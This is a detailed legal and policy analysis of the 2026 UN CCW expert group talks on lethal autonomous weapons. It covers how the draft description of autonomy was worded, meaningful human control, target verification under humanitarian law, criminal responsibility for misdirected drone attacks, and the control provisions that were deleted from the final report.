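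The chair's draft of July 2024 excluded mines by name. Sub-paragraph (c) of the 2026 drafts left questions about particular types of weapons to later talks. China said on 31 August that the discussion should not include long-standing weapons that international law already regulates, but Chile stressed that the description was not restricted to systems with artificial intelligence. Both statements are compatible with the paragraph, so the status of the simplest mines remains open.

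South Africa proposed changing "identify" to "positively identify", which it thought would add certainty about targets and make it easier to hold people accountable. Norway agreed with the sentiment but pointed out that the description would then cover only weapons able to identify a target positively and exclude those that could not, although there is "all the more reason to be concerned" about them. A treaty that covered only weapons with knowledge of their targets would have the same fault. As Norway also said, South Africa's requirement makes sense as a rule for weapons that the description already covers.

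"Identify" is better read to include mistakes, because a drone that wrongly classifies an object as a tank still attacks it on that basis. Even without "positively", a government might argue that a sufficiently bad model is not "capable of" identifying anything. It could cite a network like Shaya's, which named the right vehicle less than a quarter of the time in unfamiliar scenes. But if "identify" required a correct answer, every mistaken attack would count as evidence that the weapon was not autonomous.

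### One vehicle or one convoy

Sub-paragraph (a) has to distinguish describing targets from choosing one. An engineer who programs a drone to attack tanks has described its targets, so the drone falls within the agreed description. An operator who picks out a particular tank has chosen a target, so an attack on that tank falls outside it. The distinction is hard to apply when people choose several targets at once.

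In August the chair, In den Bosch, suggested "specific group of targets". The ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", because it feared that governments would otherwise read a group as a category, such as tanks in general. Brazil, Switzerland, Austria, Bangladesh and others agreed with the ICRC. In den Bosch replied that he had chosen the word order deliberately, because "group" would add nothing if each member had to be specific. Russia also opposed the ICRC's wording, because it wanted a group to count as a single target, without anyone having to acquire each member.

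The order of the words can change whether the description covers an attack. Suppose an officer sees a column of ten military vehicles and sends a drone to attack it, and a civilian bus joins the column before the drone arrives. Under "specific group of targets", the officer has determined the group, so the attack may fall outside the description even if the drone hits the bus. Under the ICRC's wording, "group of specific targets", the officer would have had to determine each vehicle. Nobody determined the bus, so the description would cover the attack. The law of war protects the passengers either way, but any extra rules for autonomous weapons would apply only under the ICRC's wording.

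Pakistan made the sharpest objection to the chair's version. It argued that soldiers usually determine a group by its characteristics, so if such a group counted as specific, the exclusion would undo the rule that setting characteristics is not enough. The description would then not cover a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area, the kind of weapon that, in Pakistan's view, had prompted the talks. Pakistan preferred "specific target or targets", with no mention of groups, and Mexico and Austria supported similar wording.

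The chair's phrase remained, but his statement of 4 September largely resolved these objections. He recorded that a specific group is one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they identified. The description still covers a weapon if the system itself decides which objects within a category or class to attack. Neither "tanks in general" nor a model of tank is therefore a specific group. This is close to the American directive, which also accepts a particular formation and rejects a general class.

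Norway had given the most concrete account of the phrase three days earlier, on 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript. On Norway's reading, a weapon falls outside the description if the operator determines one individual target, such as an enemy vehicle with a known number plate, or one group with a clear common identity whose members are together in space and time, such as "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". The weapon still falls within the description if the operator has picked out enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield.

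This last result is odd because the operator may know A, B and C by name and may never have seen half of the vehicles in the convoy, yet only the attack on the convoy falls outside the description. Norway's reading still has a practical advantage, because a weapon that has to look for three people in three places must search more ground and may confuse them with others. The chair's statement does not settle the case, because three scattered combatants are not a formation but could still be a grouping that the personnel determined themselves.

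When the text was still in draft, Israel could not see how setting "potential targets", which keeps a weapon within the description, differed from determining specific targets, which excludes it. An operator who marks five tanks and lets the drone choose among them seems to have done both. Israel wanted to mention only the characteristics of potential targets, while the United States wanted to delete the characteristics and keep the potential targets. The final text kept both, and the chair recorded only that delegates should read the two sentences "together and consistently". The chair's example of a formation suggests that the weapon is excluded if the five tanks are in one column, but Norway's reading would include it if they are spread over a valley.

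### A human choice that goes out of date

An operator can determine a specific target and then leave the weapon to search for it for hours. By then the choice may rest on old information, as in the example of the tank that drives away. Brazil raised this on the first morning. It accepted that the exclusion was meant to protect ordinary fire-and-forget missiles, which fly for a short time. But a loitering munition might search for its specific target for hours or even days, which Brazil thought raised the same problems as autonomy. It proposed that personnel should also have to determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland called the existing sentence a loophole, because the operator's assessment degrades the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels.

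That afternoon In den Bosch added five words to the exclusion: "and the moment of engagement". Delegations disagreed even about what this would do. Nigeria feared that it would broaden the exclusion, and Belgium later worried that it would let autonomous weapons escape. Turkey explained the logic correctly. Let C mean that the weapon has the abilities in the opening sentence, D that personnel have determined the target, and M that they have determined the moment. The description then changes as follows:

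without the addition: C and not D

with the addition: C and not (D and M)

Adding M widens the description, because a weapon must then satisfy both D and M to fall outside it, and fewer weapons satisfy both than satisfy D alone. Pakistan welcomed the phrase for this reason, and Turkey rejected it.

Opponents of the phrase had a good practical argument. Singapore pointed out that people who fire missiles and torpedoes at moving targets cannot know the exact moment of impact. Israel maintained that the essential question is who determines the target, not exactly when the weapon carries out that decision. China said that weapons "activated passively" had existed since the First World War, and that the phrase would cover many non-autonomous weapons of this kind. Britain named mines among the weapons for which nobody determines the moment.

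The argument about passively activated weapons is weaker for mines than for the cruise missiles that India mentioned, whose users know the specific target. A soldier who lays a mine has normally not determined a specific victim, so D is false and the exclusion does not apply, whatever it requires about time. The mine is therefore outside the description only if it lacks the abilities in C. If Britain and China thought that the new phrase could bring mines in, they may have doubted that the word "identify" excludes mines, or they may just have been speaking loosely.

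Several delegations looked for replacement wording that would keep Brazil's idea without requiring an exact time. Britain suggested the "circumstances of engagement", which Brazil, France, Norway and others could accept. The United States preferred "the timing of the attack", which would require planners to think about time without fixing an exact moment. Singapore objected that nobody can determine circumstances, since the weather may change and an enemy may act unexpectedly. It proposed that personnel should determine the target and "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack".

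The table shows how each version applies to a missile that an operator has locked on to a tank 30 seconds away, and to a weapon that a navy sends to hunt one named warship for a month.

| What personnel must determine, besides the target | Missile locked on a tank | Month-long hunt for one warship |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Outside the description | Outside |
| The moment of engagement (chair) | Within it on a strict reading, since nobody fixes the exact second | Within |
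| The circumstances of engagement (Britain) | Probably outside | Within, if nobody knows what will be near the ship |
| The timing of the attack (United States) | Outside | Unclear, since "within a month" might count as timing |
| Nothing, but they must take anticipated circumstances into account (Singapore) | Outside | Outside, once planners have considered them |

Brazil rejected Singapore's version on the ground that a weapon would fall outside the description merely because someone had determined the target, even if the circumstances of the attack were unknown. Brazil was right, because a planner can take anticipated circumstances into account and still have very little idea of them. The British wording would have dealt best with the warship, but Singapore's complaint about the verb was also fair. The text could have kept "determine" for the target and added a separate condition that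 the personnel reasonably foresee the circumstances.

India, Singapore and Japan thought the description should leave time to the measures of control that limit how long and over what area an autonomous weapon operates. However, those measures apply only to weapons within the description. If the navy's weapon falls outside it because someone named the warship, a limit on how long autonomous weapons may search would not apply to it. France replied that IHL still applies to every weapon outside the description, so there is no legal void. This is correct, but it would be equally true if states had agreed on no description.

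The transcripts do not show clearly how this dispute ended. On 3 September In den Bosch asked delegates to leave paragraph 25 alone because he was "still doing some thinking" on it, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. His statement of 4 September explains the exclusion only in terms of who determined the target or group, and does not mention a moment, timing or circumstances. At the same meeting Turkey, which had firmly opposed a second condition, said it was ready to join the consensus. Both facts suggest that no strict condition about time survived, but they are also consistent with a mild one. On the chair's stated understanding, a weapon falls outside the description if its users determine its target, with no stated time limit on that choice.

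### Capability instead of design

The other long dispute was over the verb "can" in the December 2025 draft. India suggested "designed to" instead, though it said this was not a red line. Israel argued for the same change at more length, saying that other weapons treaties use such language and that a weapon's design reflects its intended use. China went furthest and proposed to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It argued that the description should not cover a device meant to light up a battlefield, for example, even though such a device might kill someone in extreme circumstances.

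In den Bosch answered with the example of the German 88-millimetre gun, which was built to shoot down aircraft but proved extremely effective against tanks. Norway added that design intent is hard to prove, and that most weapons are designed to cause a physical effect, not specifically to kill people. The Chinese wording would therefore have left out most weapons that attack vehicles, including the tank-hunting drone. China's own example is also weak support for its wording, because a flare that accidentally kills someone has not identified, selected and engaged that person, so the wording with "can" would not have covered it.

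A drafting change on 31 August nearly brought back the design test by accident. In den Bosch replaced "functionally integrated" with a phrase about components "that operate together to identify, select and engage a target", which omitted "can". Ireland noticed that "to" could refer to what the makers intended the components to do. Britain, Russia, Pakistan and the United States asked for "can" to be restored, while Israel and Greece preferred to keep "to". By 4 September the wording was "is capable of". In den Bosch recorded that the description does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in those terms.

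Britain wanted the reverse in the argument about sensitive mines, when it warned that "capable of" would cover far too much. That danger is smaller here, because few munitions can identify, select and engage a target by themselves, whereas almost any can explode under a person in some rare situation.

The choice creates a tension with the exclusion, because capability is a property of the weapon, while the exclusion depends on how the target is determined in a particular attack. A drone might have two modes, one in which an operator marks a vehicle and one in which the drone searches for vehicles itself. It always has the capability, but the exclusion removes it from the description for any attack in which an operator marks the target. If the drone searches for its own target the next day, the description covers it again. Czechia accepted this kind of result and said that one has to look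 at what people and machines each do in a particular operation, not only at the system's technical architecture.

While the drone is in a depot, there is no attack and no personnel have determined anything, so the exclusion does not apply. The natural reading is that the description covers the drone because of what it can do, much as the American directive classes a weapon by its modes. However, the drafters do not seem to have discussed stored weapons in these terms, and a government could argue that a drone it means to use only with marked targets was never autonomous.

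### The tests the paragraph combines

The description's opening sentence is mainly a machine-selection test, with identification as an extra condition. The exclusion in sub-paragraph (a) is a narrow user-knowledge test. Users have to determine the target, but on the chair's reading they do not have to know when or where the weapon will strike it. The group openly rejected the design-purpose test. The description does not require the machine to understand its situation or its commander's intent, nor does it require accuracy, because the group did not adopt the wording "positively identify". Only those who think a sensor reading is enough to identify and select a target can read the description as a trigger test.

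| Weapon | Can it identify, select and engage by itself? | Within paragraph 25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Only if reacting to weight counts as identifying | Disputed |
| Influence mine | More plausibly if it tells types of ship apart | Disputed for a simple relay, probably yes for newer mines |
| CAPTOR | Yes | Yes |
| Sensor-fuzed submunition | Yes | Yes, unless the crew has determined a particular formation |
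| Harpy | Yes | Yes, unless its users have determined one particular radar |
| Phalanx | Yes, in automatic mode | Yes, if the crew switches it on before it knows of an attack |
| Drone with a lock | No, the operator identifies and selects | No |
| Drone with a learned model | Yes | Yes, unless its users send it against one tank or convoy |

States could disagree about whether the description covers the Phalanx gun. Czechia did not want the description to cover defensive systems that have to react within seconds. Norway would have included them but did not think they raised particular concerns. If a ship's crew sees six missiles approaching on radar and then turns on the gun's automatic mode, the crew could say that it has determined a specific group of targets, much like a convoy. If the gun is already in automatic mode when the missiles appear, the crew has determined no target. Whether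 the description covers the same gun firing at the same missiles would then depend on when the crew turned on the automatic mode.

When a unit sends the tank-hunting drone to search ten square kilometres, the paragraph gives the answer most people would expect. Its answer is more doubtful when the unit sends the drone after a convoy that a scout saw an hour ago. The convoy may have gone, and the drone's model may be no better at telling tanks from tractors than it was in the area search.

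### The Review Conference

In den Bosch presented the report in September to the preparatory committee, whose discussion is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report then went to the CCW's Review Conference, which met from 16 to 20 November 2026. The GGE recommended that the conference consider and endorse the agreed elements, without prejudging what kind of instrument they might become, and decide by consensus how the group's work would continue.

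States already disagreed about whether the group's work should lead to negotiations. On 31 August, Brazil said on behalf of 39 parties that the June draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. It wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and said that another mandate merely to deliberate would not solve anything. Russia saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussions. Turkey had joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the elements created no new obligations, and said that the group's work should not form the basis of a legally binding instrument.

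The conference gave the GGE a two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument whose legal form is still open. This was more than the discussion forum Russia wanted and less than the negotiating mandate Austria had asked for. The legal form affects how much the unresolved points in paragraph 25 matter. Two governments could accept different interpretations of "specific group of targets" in a political declaration, but in a binding protocol the phrase could determine whether a particular attack broke a rule.

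Sub-paragraph (c) allows the group to reopen the description, which somewhat reassured Norway. But Norway also warned that a ceiling is hard to change once set, and that narrowing a broad description later would be easier than broadening a narrow one. The GGE still works by consensus, so any other party can stop Brazil from adding a limit on old targeting decisions or China from restoring "designed to".

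## What each test means for human control and responsibility

The central demand of any future instrument will probably be that people stay in control of the weapons it covers. The best-known version of this demand dates from 2013, when the campaign group Article 36 asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The control has to be "meaningful" because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack without usefully controlling any of them. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes divided the idea into four parts: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement with a chance to intervene; and accountability.

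The phrase "meaningful human control" spread partly because governments that disagreed about whether a mine is autonomous could still agree that somebody should control it. But "meaningful" is no more precise than "select". This vagueness is a bigger problem when a weapon's firing rule is learned, because nobody can write out the rule that a person is supposed to control.

### Tracking and tracing

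*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for human control of a machine. It adapts a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control an action if the mechanism that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. First, the system must track the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons, or the facts behind them, change. Second, it must be possible to trace the system's behaviour to at least one person involved in designing or using it who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

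Suppose the officer who launches the tank-hunting drone wants to destroy a vehicle only if it is a tank, belongs to the enemy, has a crew that is still fighting, has no civilians around it and still matters to the mission. The drone's model responds at best to the first condition, and to the second if the enemy's tanks look different. If the crew climbs out with raised hands, the officer no longer has a reason to attack, but the drone will still dive at the tank.

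An engineer who reads a hand-written rule, such as an anti-radar weapon's limits for frequency and pulse length, can see that it does not respond to the presence of civilians. Engineers can't inspect a learned rule this way, so testers have to change one fact at a time in realistic scenes and see whether the system's score changes. Five true-or-false facts give 32 combinations, and testing each in ten kinds of terrain requires 320 sets of images. Developers would have few images for some of these sets, such as those showing tanks whose crews are surrendering.

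Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to the whole system, including people and procedures. So a mine whose fuze responds only to weight can still track its commander's reasons fairly well, as long as a fence keeps everything but enemy tanks off the road where it lies. An army can likewise compensate for what the drone's model misses by sending the drone out for only a few minutes over ground where scouts have found no civilians. Adding a person to the system does not guarantee tracking, since that person may approve whatever the software proposes.

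Tracing is difficult with a learned rule because the necessary knowledge is usually split among several people. The developers know which images went into training, the testers know the error rates on their own range, and the officer knows what traffic to expect. None of them alone can predict how the drone will behave over a particular road on a particular afternoon. It is reasonable for tracing to require someone who knows which vehicles the model confuses with tanks, how much worse it performs in unfamiliar terrain, and when those figures go out of date. It is less reasonable to require someone who can explain the value of each of ten million parameters, because no learned weapon could pass that test, and commanders already answer for human gunners whose brains nobody can explain in that detail.

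Older ship-defence guns make human control easier. The Dutch peace organisation PAX notes in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that users are nearby and can adapt or deactivate the guns, and that a target profile as simple as a projectile in the sky helps operators understand what might trigger the weapon. PAX is more concerned about newer systems with complex target recognition, greater mobility or the ability to cooperate in swarms.

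A weapon can meet the tracing condition and fail the tracking condition, or the reverse. A soldier who buries a mine under a public road understands it perfectly, so tracing is easy, but the mine doesn't track any good reason for attacking one vehicle and sparing another. An excellent drone used by an untrained unit may track its users' reasons well, even though nobody in the unit understands it.

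Tracing can also become a formality. An army could name a responsible officer for every launch and give that officer a two-page summary of the model. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people who take the blame for a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's requirement of real understanding is meant to prevent this, but they do not set a level that a court could apply.

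### What an attacker has to verify, and when

Under IHL, the knowledge that counts is that of the people who plan or decide upon an attack, because they have the duty to verify targets. That duty covers only what is feasible. The CCW's protocols explain feasible precautions as those practicable or practically possible in the circumstances. No percentage of certainty is required, and an attacker who checked properly but made an honest mistake has not necessarily broken the law.

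It also does not state how early the check may take place, and the ICRC and Sari disagree on this point for weapons that find their own targets within a category.

Sari's argument begins with the many decisions NATO forces make when selecting targets. Political authorities define the kinds of target that planners may consider. Analysts then locate and describe candidates, and reviewers check whether each one is a lawful objective before placing it on a target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list. Commanders rank the approved targets. Just before an attack, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. For targets that appear unexpectedly, people apply similar criteria with less time and often less detail.

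People have already chosen the category of target, so an autonomous weapon takes over only some of the last steps in targeting. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon. Drafters should therefore worry less about whether "and" or "or" joins the verbs in a definition than about how the work is divided between operator and machine.

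Sari breaks verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and establishing which individual person or object the attack will hit. An operator who activates a searching weapon cannot yet have completed the duty to verify, because the last element is still missing.

The table applies the four elements to the tank-hunting drone and to an identical drone with a model that looks for lorries.

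| Element of verification | Drone that hunts tanks | Drone that hunts lorries |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Scouts before launch, the camera afterwards | The same |
| Assessing reliability | Testers before launch, for the conditions they tested | The same |
| Deciding whether the target is lawful | The officer before launch, since tanks are military objectives by nature | Nobody, unless a person learns what each lorry is doing |
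| Establishing which object the attack will hit | The drone, after launch | The drone, after launch |

The officer can do much more of the work in advance for tanks than for lorries, but in both cases the last element is left to the machine if nobody is watching.

The proportionality assessment has to come after the target is verified, so if the officer has not fully verified the target at launch, that assessment cannot be complete either. A tank in an empty field requires a different assessment from the same tank beside a school, and at launch the officer does not know which situation the drone will find.

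This is a problem for the ICRC's position that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. If part of the duty remains after launch and no person is in contact with the drone, either the drone performs that part or nobody does. One could reply that the officer performs the duty using the drone as a tool, as a gunner uses a rangefinder. That is plausible for gathering information, but less so for deciding whether a particular lorry is carrying soldiers. Armies could instead keep a person in contact with the drone until it attacks. They could also restrict such weapons to places where nothing of legal importance is likely to change after launch, which is close to what the ICRC wants.

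### Whether a class and an error rate are enough

An officer who launches a searching drone can know what class of target it looks for and how often it makes mistakes. The main practical disagreement is whether this knowledge can replace knowledge of the specific object the drone strikes.

The argument in favour starts from the premise that every method of verification has an error rate, including a tired gunner's eyesight. If gunners hit the wrong object in 10 of 100 attacks and a drone does so in 5, requiring gunners may lead to more civilian deaths. Tanks are military objectives wherever they stand, so an officer who knows that the drone attacks tanks, and how often it errs on that terrain, knows most of what matters about the target. Pilots also rely on instruments when they fire at aircraft they cannot see.

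The counterargument is that an error rate over a hundred attacks gives no information about the vehicle the drone is about to hit. At launch, the officer believes the drone will hit a tank, but would believe this just as firmly if it were going to hit a bus, so the belief fails Nozick's first condition for knowledge. Courts are wary of similar evidence. In an example by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, most spectators at a rodeo got in without paying, yet few lawyers would hold any one of them liable on that figure alone. A pilot's instrument readings, unlike an error rate, depend on the particular aircraft ahead.

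The word "feasible" settles part of this disagreement. Suppose the drone hits something other than a tank in 5 of 100 attacks. An operator who sees its video before each attack would stop four of those five mistakes, but would also wrongly stop about 5 of the 95 correct attacks. If the video link works, the operator can feasibly look, and a low error rate does not excuse an army for skipping this check.

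If jamming makes that look impossible, the target class and the error rate are the best information the officer will have. They are a reasonable substitute only if the class is military by nature and testers measured the error rate in similar terrain and traffic. The same drone can be mostly right near an assembly area and mostly wrong over a main road, so a single error rate on a data sheet would be worth little. Even a good local error rate doesn't account for a crew that has surrendered. The officer can also choose not to launch.

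### The commander and the bus

A commander sends the drone to search ten square kilometres, knowing from tests in similar terrain that 5 of every 100 attacks hit something other than a tank. The drone dives on a civilian bus and kills the passengers.

Under the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), intentionally directing an attack against civilians is a war crime. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge for crimes under the Statute, unless the Statute provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The commander did not mean to hit the bus, and being aware of a 5 per cent risk is much less than being aware that a drone will hit a bus, so on this reading the commander is probably not guilty.

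Lawyers disagree about whether taking a known risk can ever be enough for criminal responsibility. In common-law systems, recklessness means knowingly taking a substantial risk without justification. Civil-law systems have a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, which covers a person who foresees a possible result and accepts it. In 2007, ICC pre-trial judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, thought Article 30 included *dolus eventualis*. Other ICC judges rejected this in the Bemba case in 2009, and in 2014 the Appeals Chamber in Lubanga's case required "virtual certainty".

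In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. Its trial judges held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly. They took that word from Additional Protocol I, whereas the ICC's Rome Statute uses "intentionally". A national court that applies the Protocol's wording might therefore convict a reckless commander whom the ICC would acquit.

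Marta Bo examined this problem in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in Light of the Mens Rea of the War Crime of Attacking Civilians in the ICC Statute* (2021). A person who uses an autonomous weapon will more often take a risk with civilian lives than set out to kill civilians. So whether there is a gap in criminal responsibility depends largely on whether the crime of attacking civilians includes such risk-taking.

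The next table varies what the commander knew before the drone hit the bus.

| What the commander knew | Guilty if the law requires virtual certainty? | Guilty if recklessness is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The bus was the only vehicle in the area, and the model always mistakes such buses for tanks | Very probably | Yes |
| Four of five alarms on that road are false | Arguable | Probably |
| 5 of 100 attacks are wrong, and buses use the road | Probably not | Depends on whether the military need justified the risk |
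| 5 of 100 attacks are wrong, and scouts had seen no civilian traffic | No | Probably not |
| Nothing, because the commander had not opened the test report | No | Only if the commander suspected what it contained |

The outcome in the row about false alarms is uncertain because 80 per cent is not virtual certainty. But a commander who launches a drone where it is much more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a tank will struggle to persuade a court that the attack was directed at tanks. Judges in The Hague have sometimes treated an indiscriminate attack as evidence that the attacker was targeting civilians.

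Repeated launches also complicate the commander's defence. If the commander launches 60 drones that each attack something, and each attack has an independent 5 per cent chance of hitting the wrong target, the expected number of wrong attacks is three and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. The commander can be nearly certain that the campaign will hit something other than a tank, but not that any particular launch will. A prosecutor could argue that this near-certainty meets Article 30 if the campaign counts as a single attack. The defence would answer that every general who orders a long bombardment knows some shells will land in the wrong place, and that knowing this is not the same as directing an attack at civilians.

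The defence has a good point about criminal law, which is one reason to hesitate before adding recklessness to the Statute. But requiring virtual certainty rewards ignorance, because a commander who reads the test report gives prosecutors more evidence than one who doesn't read it.

Other grounds for conviction are narrow. Under Article 28, military commanders can be responsible for crimes by their forces that they should have known about, but somebody under their command must have committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. The Statute also makes it a crime to launch an attack that will cause clearly excessive incidental harm to civilians, but again only if the attacker knows that it will. Developers are even harder to convict as accomplices, because the Statute requires that they aided the crime for the purpose of facilitating it.

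The state can still owe compensation when no individual is guilty. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. The bus passengers' families may therefore have a claim against the state if the attack broke the law, although they may struggle to find a court that will hear it.

The draft the GGE discussed in March 2026 stated that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. Stop Killer Robots welcomed this in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), adding that meaningful responsibility is only possible with meaningful human control. The principle prevents an army from blaming a drone, but it does not identify anyone who had the state of mind that a crime requires.

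### The control provisions of September 2026

The GGE's texts call for "human judgement and control", without "meaningful". One of the side events in the UNODA programme for the final session referred in its title to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The most important provision is paragraph 36 of the group's report. Human Rights Watch (2026) described four components in the draft and urged governments to keep them:

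- A responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess compliance with legal obligations and ethical considerations.
- Limits on scale, types of target, time, space and the number of engagements.
- Assurance that only a human can change the weapon's target and mission parameters.
- The ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

In an earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the CCW GGE on LAWS asked states to ensure that those responsible for using a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects, and gave this as the reason for the limits. The group had already called for limits on targets, duration and scope, as well as training for operators, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023).

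Governments removed a good deal of text during the final week. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, compares the published report with the June draft.

| Subject | Drafts before the final week | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Types of target, duration and area | Limits required | Not among the deletions that Hankyoreh 21 lists |
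| Number of autonomous engagements | Limit required | Removed |
| Target and mission parameters | No substantial change without a person's action or approval | Removed, according to Hankyoreh 21, though Turkey's statement suggests that some wording stayed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required | All four terms removed |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires | Use prohibited | Removed |

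The evidence about mission parameters conflicts. According to the United Nations transcript, a few hours before the group adopted the report, Turkey said it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had authorised earlier. That statement makes sense only if the text still mentioned parameters at that point. The group may have deleted the mention that evening, or replaced a strict ban on unapproved changes with milder wording.

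A rule on mission parameters would stop a drone's software from widening its own mission, but it would not address recognition errors. Suppose an officer authorises attacks on tanks within ten square kilometres. A drone that adds lorries to its targets has changed its parameters. If its model instead misidentifies a lorry as a tank, the parameters stay the same, even though the drone hits the same lorry. The deleted requirement of predictability addressed such errors.

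States disagreed partly over how much predictability to require. Turkey said that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that, but that a system still had to be predictable. Russia, India and Israel found terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" unclear. The next day, a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, including one of traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. This is much easier to satisfy than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, since an engineer can add a data recorder to a drone even if no one understands its model.

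Israel also objected to the paragraph prohibiting weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States considered the paragraph redundant. Austria could not understand the objections, because the paragraph had long been in the text and in its view restated existing law. Israel is right that attackers need not foresee everything, but a weapon whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires is already unlawful. The paragraph's deletion may therefore not change what states must do, but it removes a plain statement of that rule from the document where users of autonomous weapons would look for it.

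A weaker requirement replaced the four deleted terms. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that the risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is close to the sensible reading of the tracing condition, because it concerns a weapon's behaviour and not its parameters. It is unclear how much testing is needed to meet this requirement.

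### What the word order changes

Hankyoreh 21 reports that Portugal, Pakistan and others opposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" because "human" would no longer clearly apply to "control", so a machine might exercise the control without human involvement. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece had told the meeting that it was of "paramount importance" for the use of these weapons to remain subject to human judgement and control.

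Pakistan explained in September 2025 how human judgement differs from human control. Human judgement is deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken the feasible precautions. Human control is the power to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target or method. The officer who launches the drone may judge well and lose control a minute later when the radio link fails. An operator who can stop every attack without knowing what the drone has found has control but little basis for judgement.

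Britain took the view that only humans exercise judgement. If so, "human" is redundant before "judgement", where the new word order puts it. The adjective is needed before "control", because a machine can control things in an ordinary sense, as an autopilot controls an aircraft. The British view also bears on Sari's argument, because if a drone cannot exercise judgement, any part of verification that requires judgement must either happen before launch or involve a person afterwards.

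Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the United States had resisted the term "human control" since at least March 2026, when it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. An officer could exercise good faith and care at launch and then have no influence over what follows. Turkey accepted "control and human judgement" but said the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory committee that human control was important but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves.

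Turkey's point about constant control is sound for some weapons. A missile that flies for 30 seconds to a tank its operator has marked does not need a person steering it, and nobody steers an artillery shell. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account does not require constant direct control either. But a drone that searches for two hours without constant control needs something else to compensate, such as a smaller area, a shorter time limit or a class of target that is always lawful.

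The ICRC considered even the fuller July draft insufficient for a treaty. It wanted to restore the December draft's limit to military objectives by nature and to ban systems that people trigger. It also asked governments to keep the requirement to test weapons in realistic and variable environments, arguing that testing helps make human control meaningful. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the adopted report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks, but still called it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) points out that the instrument the November conference asked for instead has no clear content.

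### How each test distributes the duties

The control provisions apply only to weapons within the description, so each test for autonomy also determines which users have any duties those provisions add to the general law. If Turkey is right that references to control add nothing to IHL, whether a drone falls within the description makes little difference to an army's freedom or to civilians' protection. The difference becomes large if states adopt the limits the ICRC wants.

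Under the machine-understanding test, the special duties would not apply to any of the eight weapons. Existing IHL would still bind the commander who launches the tank-hunting drone, but no special rule would limit the drone's search to an hour or require tests over the kind of road where it will fly. Lawyers would have to derive such requirements from general words like "feasible", and those working for different governments might reach different answers.

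Under the machine-selection test, the special duties would normally apply to the drone but not to the pressure mine. This exclusion does limited harm on land because existing treaties already deal with mines. It does more harm at sea, where a navy could call an advanced influence mine a mere trigger, leaving its users with few specific rules.

The trigger test would impose special duties on users of almost all these weapons, so drafters would have to grade the duties by weapon. A rule that a person must be able to stop every attack suits the Phalanx, whose crew is on the ship, but a soldier cannot stop a pressure mine after leaving the minefield. A rule that users must understand the target profile is easy to meet with the mine and difficult with the drone. Stop Killer Robots (2025) asked for this kind of structure, with prohibitions and positive obligations inside a broad description of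 autonomous weapons. The disadvantage is that protection then depends on the details of the graded duties, which governments removed most readily in September.

The user-knowledge test applies the extra duties to attacks in which the connection between a person's decision and the victim is weakest. An operator who marks a bus, believing it is a tank, has made an ordinary mistake about a particular object, and investigators can ask what the operator saw. A commander who sent a drone to search for targets held no such belief about the bus. But the test also gives units a reason to describe vague choices as specific ones, because an army can avoid the extra duties by showing that somebody determined the target.

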